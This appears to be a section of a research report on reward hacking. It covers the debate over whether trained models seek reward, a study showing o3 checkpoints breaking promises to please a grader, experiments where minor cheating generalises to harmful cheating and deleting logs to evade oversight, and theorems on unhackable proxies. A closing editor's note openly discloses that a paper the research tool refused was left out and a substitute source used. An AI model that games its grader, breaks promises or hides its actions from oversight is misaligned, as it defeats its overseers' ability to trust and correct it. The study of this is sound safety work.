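In the comments on Turner's post, Paul Christiano, who told the story of the wedding parties, defended the opposing view. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will favour that policy over time. The two policies get the same reward only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always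 do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest.

Steve Byrnes took a middle position, claiming only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Training can produce a policy with slightly lower reward if something else in the method favours it. An agent that comes to care about the task early and understands its situation might also avoid experiences that would change its aim.

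The formula for the best policy π* shows how much a small reward advantage could matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs comes from reasoning about the grader, and these outputs all score 0.99 while the others score 0.95. Training multiplies their odds by exp(0.04/β). Their share in the best policy is about 5% for β = 0.01 and 75% for β = 0.005. If the starting model never reasons about the grader, the share stays at zero. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often the starting model reasons about the grader and how much extra reward this earns.

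Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. The pretraining data usually includes text about rewards and graders, so the starting share is unlikely to be zero. This favours Christiano's view more for large language models than for the robots and simple agents in most of Turner's examples.

### A test of what the model responds to

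A model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims at the task, as long as the grader rewards the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model has learned about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

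They then gave both copies a coding task that each could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
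| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, although the same documents implied that OpenAI's leadership did not reward it.

To check whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding tests in which the documents described conflicting style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

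This is direct evidence that training can make a language model respond to what it has learned about its grader, which counts against a confident reading of Turner's argument. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final aim, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that satisfies the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The promise test doesn't present Turner's choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, since the late checkpoint broke its promise most often when doing so both completed the task and pleased the grader. The results also come from unfinished checkpoints, which may behave differently from a released model.

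The same method could test whether a story generator writes author's notes out of habit or as a strategy for scoring well. Designers could fine-tune one copy on documents implying that the grader rewards the notes and another on documents implying that it penalises them. If the notes are a habit, both copies should keep writing them, but if they are a strategy, the second copy should stop.

### Whether one hack leads to others

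A model that learns to exploit one score might become more willing to exploit others. Højmark and colleagues found a sign of this in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Another experiment tested whether hacks that do little harm lead to worse ones. The researchers had a language model generate 8,993 tasks. Each task's prompt explained how the reward would be calculated and listed the available commands. In one task, an AI system flies a drone through a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot in the camera's images. It can raise its score by starting new fires with a welding torch, and then delete the torch's entries from the flight log.

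The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 example answers that earned the highest reward, cheating wherever that raised the reward. Cheating in these training tasks did only minor harm. After fine-tuning, the rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on test tasks where cheating required doing serious harm and evading oversight. In a second version, the training tasks had no oversight, so the examples contained no evasion. Successful cheating on the same kind of test still rose from 23% to 50%. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, cheating spread very little to the test tasks in that second version.

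Effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and when contractors checked 25 of the tasks that allowed cheating, 22 worked as intended. But the experiment made cheating unusually prominent. The prompts stated that the model was in training and spelled out the scoring rule, and the test tasks had the same structure as the training tasks. The model also learned by imitating finished examples of cheating, whereas in reinforcement learning it would have had to find ways to cheat on its own.

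Applying these results to author's notes takes a further inference, because the fine-tuning examples in the experiments showed a scoring rule, a forbidden action and the reward for taking it. A generator trained on accepted author's notes would get only examples of a harmless genre in an odd place, with nothing to connect them to cheating. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that even shortcuts that seem benign can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. That is plausible when the examples mention the evaluator, but these experiments didn't test whether selecting a safe genre has the same effect.

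### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

The broadest conclusion people draw is that every proxy fails under enough optimisation. Its strongest formal support is a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about *unhackable* pairs of rewards. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, though a change may raise the proxy and leave the true reward the same. Over the set of all policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. In the second case, the proxy is as good a guide as the goal itself.

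Suppose the designers of a story system could score how well a text meets the goal. The proxy is a perfect injury classifier that gives 1 to a text without injuries and 0 to a text with any.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always continues the story safely | 1 | 1 |
| Always writes an author's note | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always continues the story with an injury | 0 | 0 |
| Continues safely 75% of the time, with an injury 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

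If only the first three policies are possible, the pair is unhackable. The proxy gives a safe story and an author's note the same reward, but it never gives the worse of two policies a higher reward. Adding the fourth policy, which mixes two of the others at random, makes the pair hackable. Switching from the mixture to author's notes raises the proxy reward from 0.75 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 0.75 to 0.5.

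The percentages in the mixture come from a simple version of the proof. Author's notes are worth the same as a mixture with 50% safe stories by true reward, and the same as one with 100% by proxy reward. Any mixture between the two, such as 75%, is better than the notes by true reward and worse by proxy reward. The same argument works for any policy that the two rewards place at different points between the best and the worst, so the rewards must agree about every policy to avoid a reversal. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that can't mix whole courses of action, but they reach the same result.

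The conclusion is weaker if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in such a set behave differently, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But this result doesn't give designers a way to find such a proxy or check whether theirs qualifies. The original theorem still holds if the set is restricted to policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room to adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction.

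A language model samples its words from probabilities that training adjusts by small amounts, so designers can't count on the exception for finite sets when they choose a proxy. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy in advance, but any particular run passes through a finite number of checkpoints, and the true reward may still rise with the proxy through all of them.

An unhackable proxy isn't enough for a good result either. Among the first three policies in the table, the proxy scores safe stories no higher than author's notes, so a training run could end with one or the other.

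Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict because it counts every reversal, including those that training would never reach. In their example, a robot is learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable, but nobody needs to worry that training will reach that policy. They suggest that later work should ignore small losses, or weigh each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

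*Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the starting model. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose that training in the story example produces a model that writes only author's notes, which have a true reward of 0.5. If the starting model was the 75% mixture, the result is worse than the start and counts as hacking. If the starting model continued safely only 40% of the time, its true reward was 0.4, so the same result is an improvement and does not count as hacking. Whether a proxy is hackable by this definition therefore depends on where training starts.

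Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that reward hacking is inevitable, in what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs receive the same score. Optimisation then pushes the model towards whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce, and the model and its evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

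The first step of that argument is sound. In the table, for example, a safe story and an author's note both score 1. The later steps describe tendencies. A filter keeps the relative probabilities of the texts it accepts, so equal scores alone don't make the model write notes instead of stories. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for several environments. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so the hacking was common but not inevitable.

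More optimisation could still have caused failures in the other four. Pang and colleagues note that more capable agents in the same experiments exploited the proxy better and ended up with lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results offer limited reassurance. They advise treating a learned reward as a way to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

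---

*Note to the editor, not part of the report: this section leaves out "School of Reward Hacks", which the brief asked for. The researcher's note says the research tool refused that paper as "not to be used" and asks you to decide whether the authors' post may stand. I saw no decision, so I used a comparable fine-tuning experiment from the background pages instead. If you clear the post, it belongs under "Whether one hack leads to others".*
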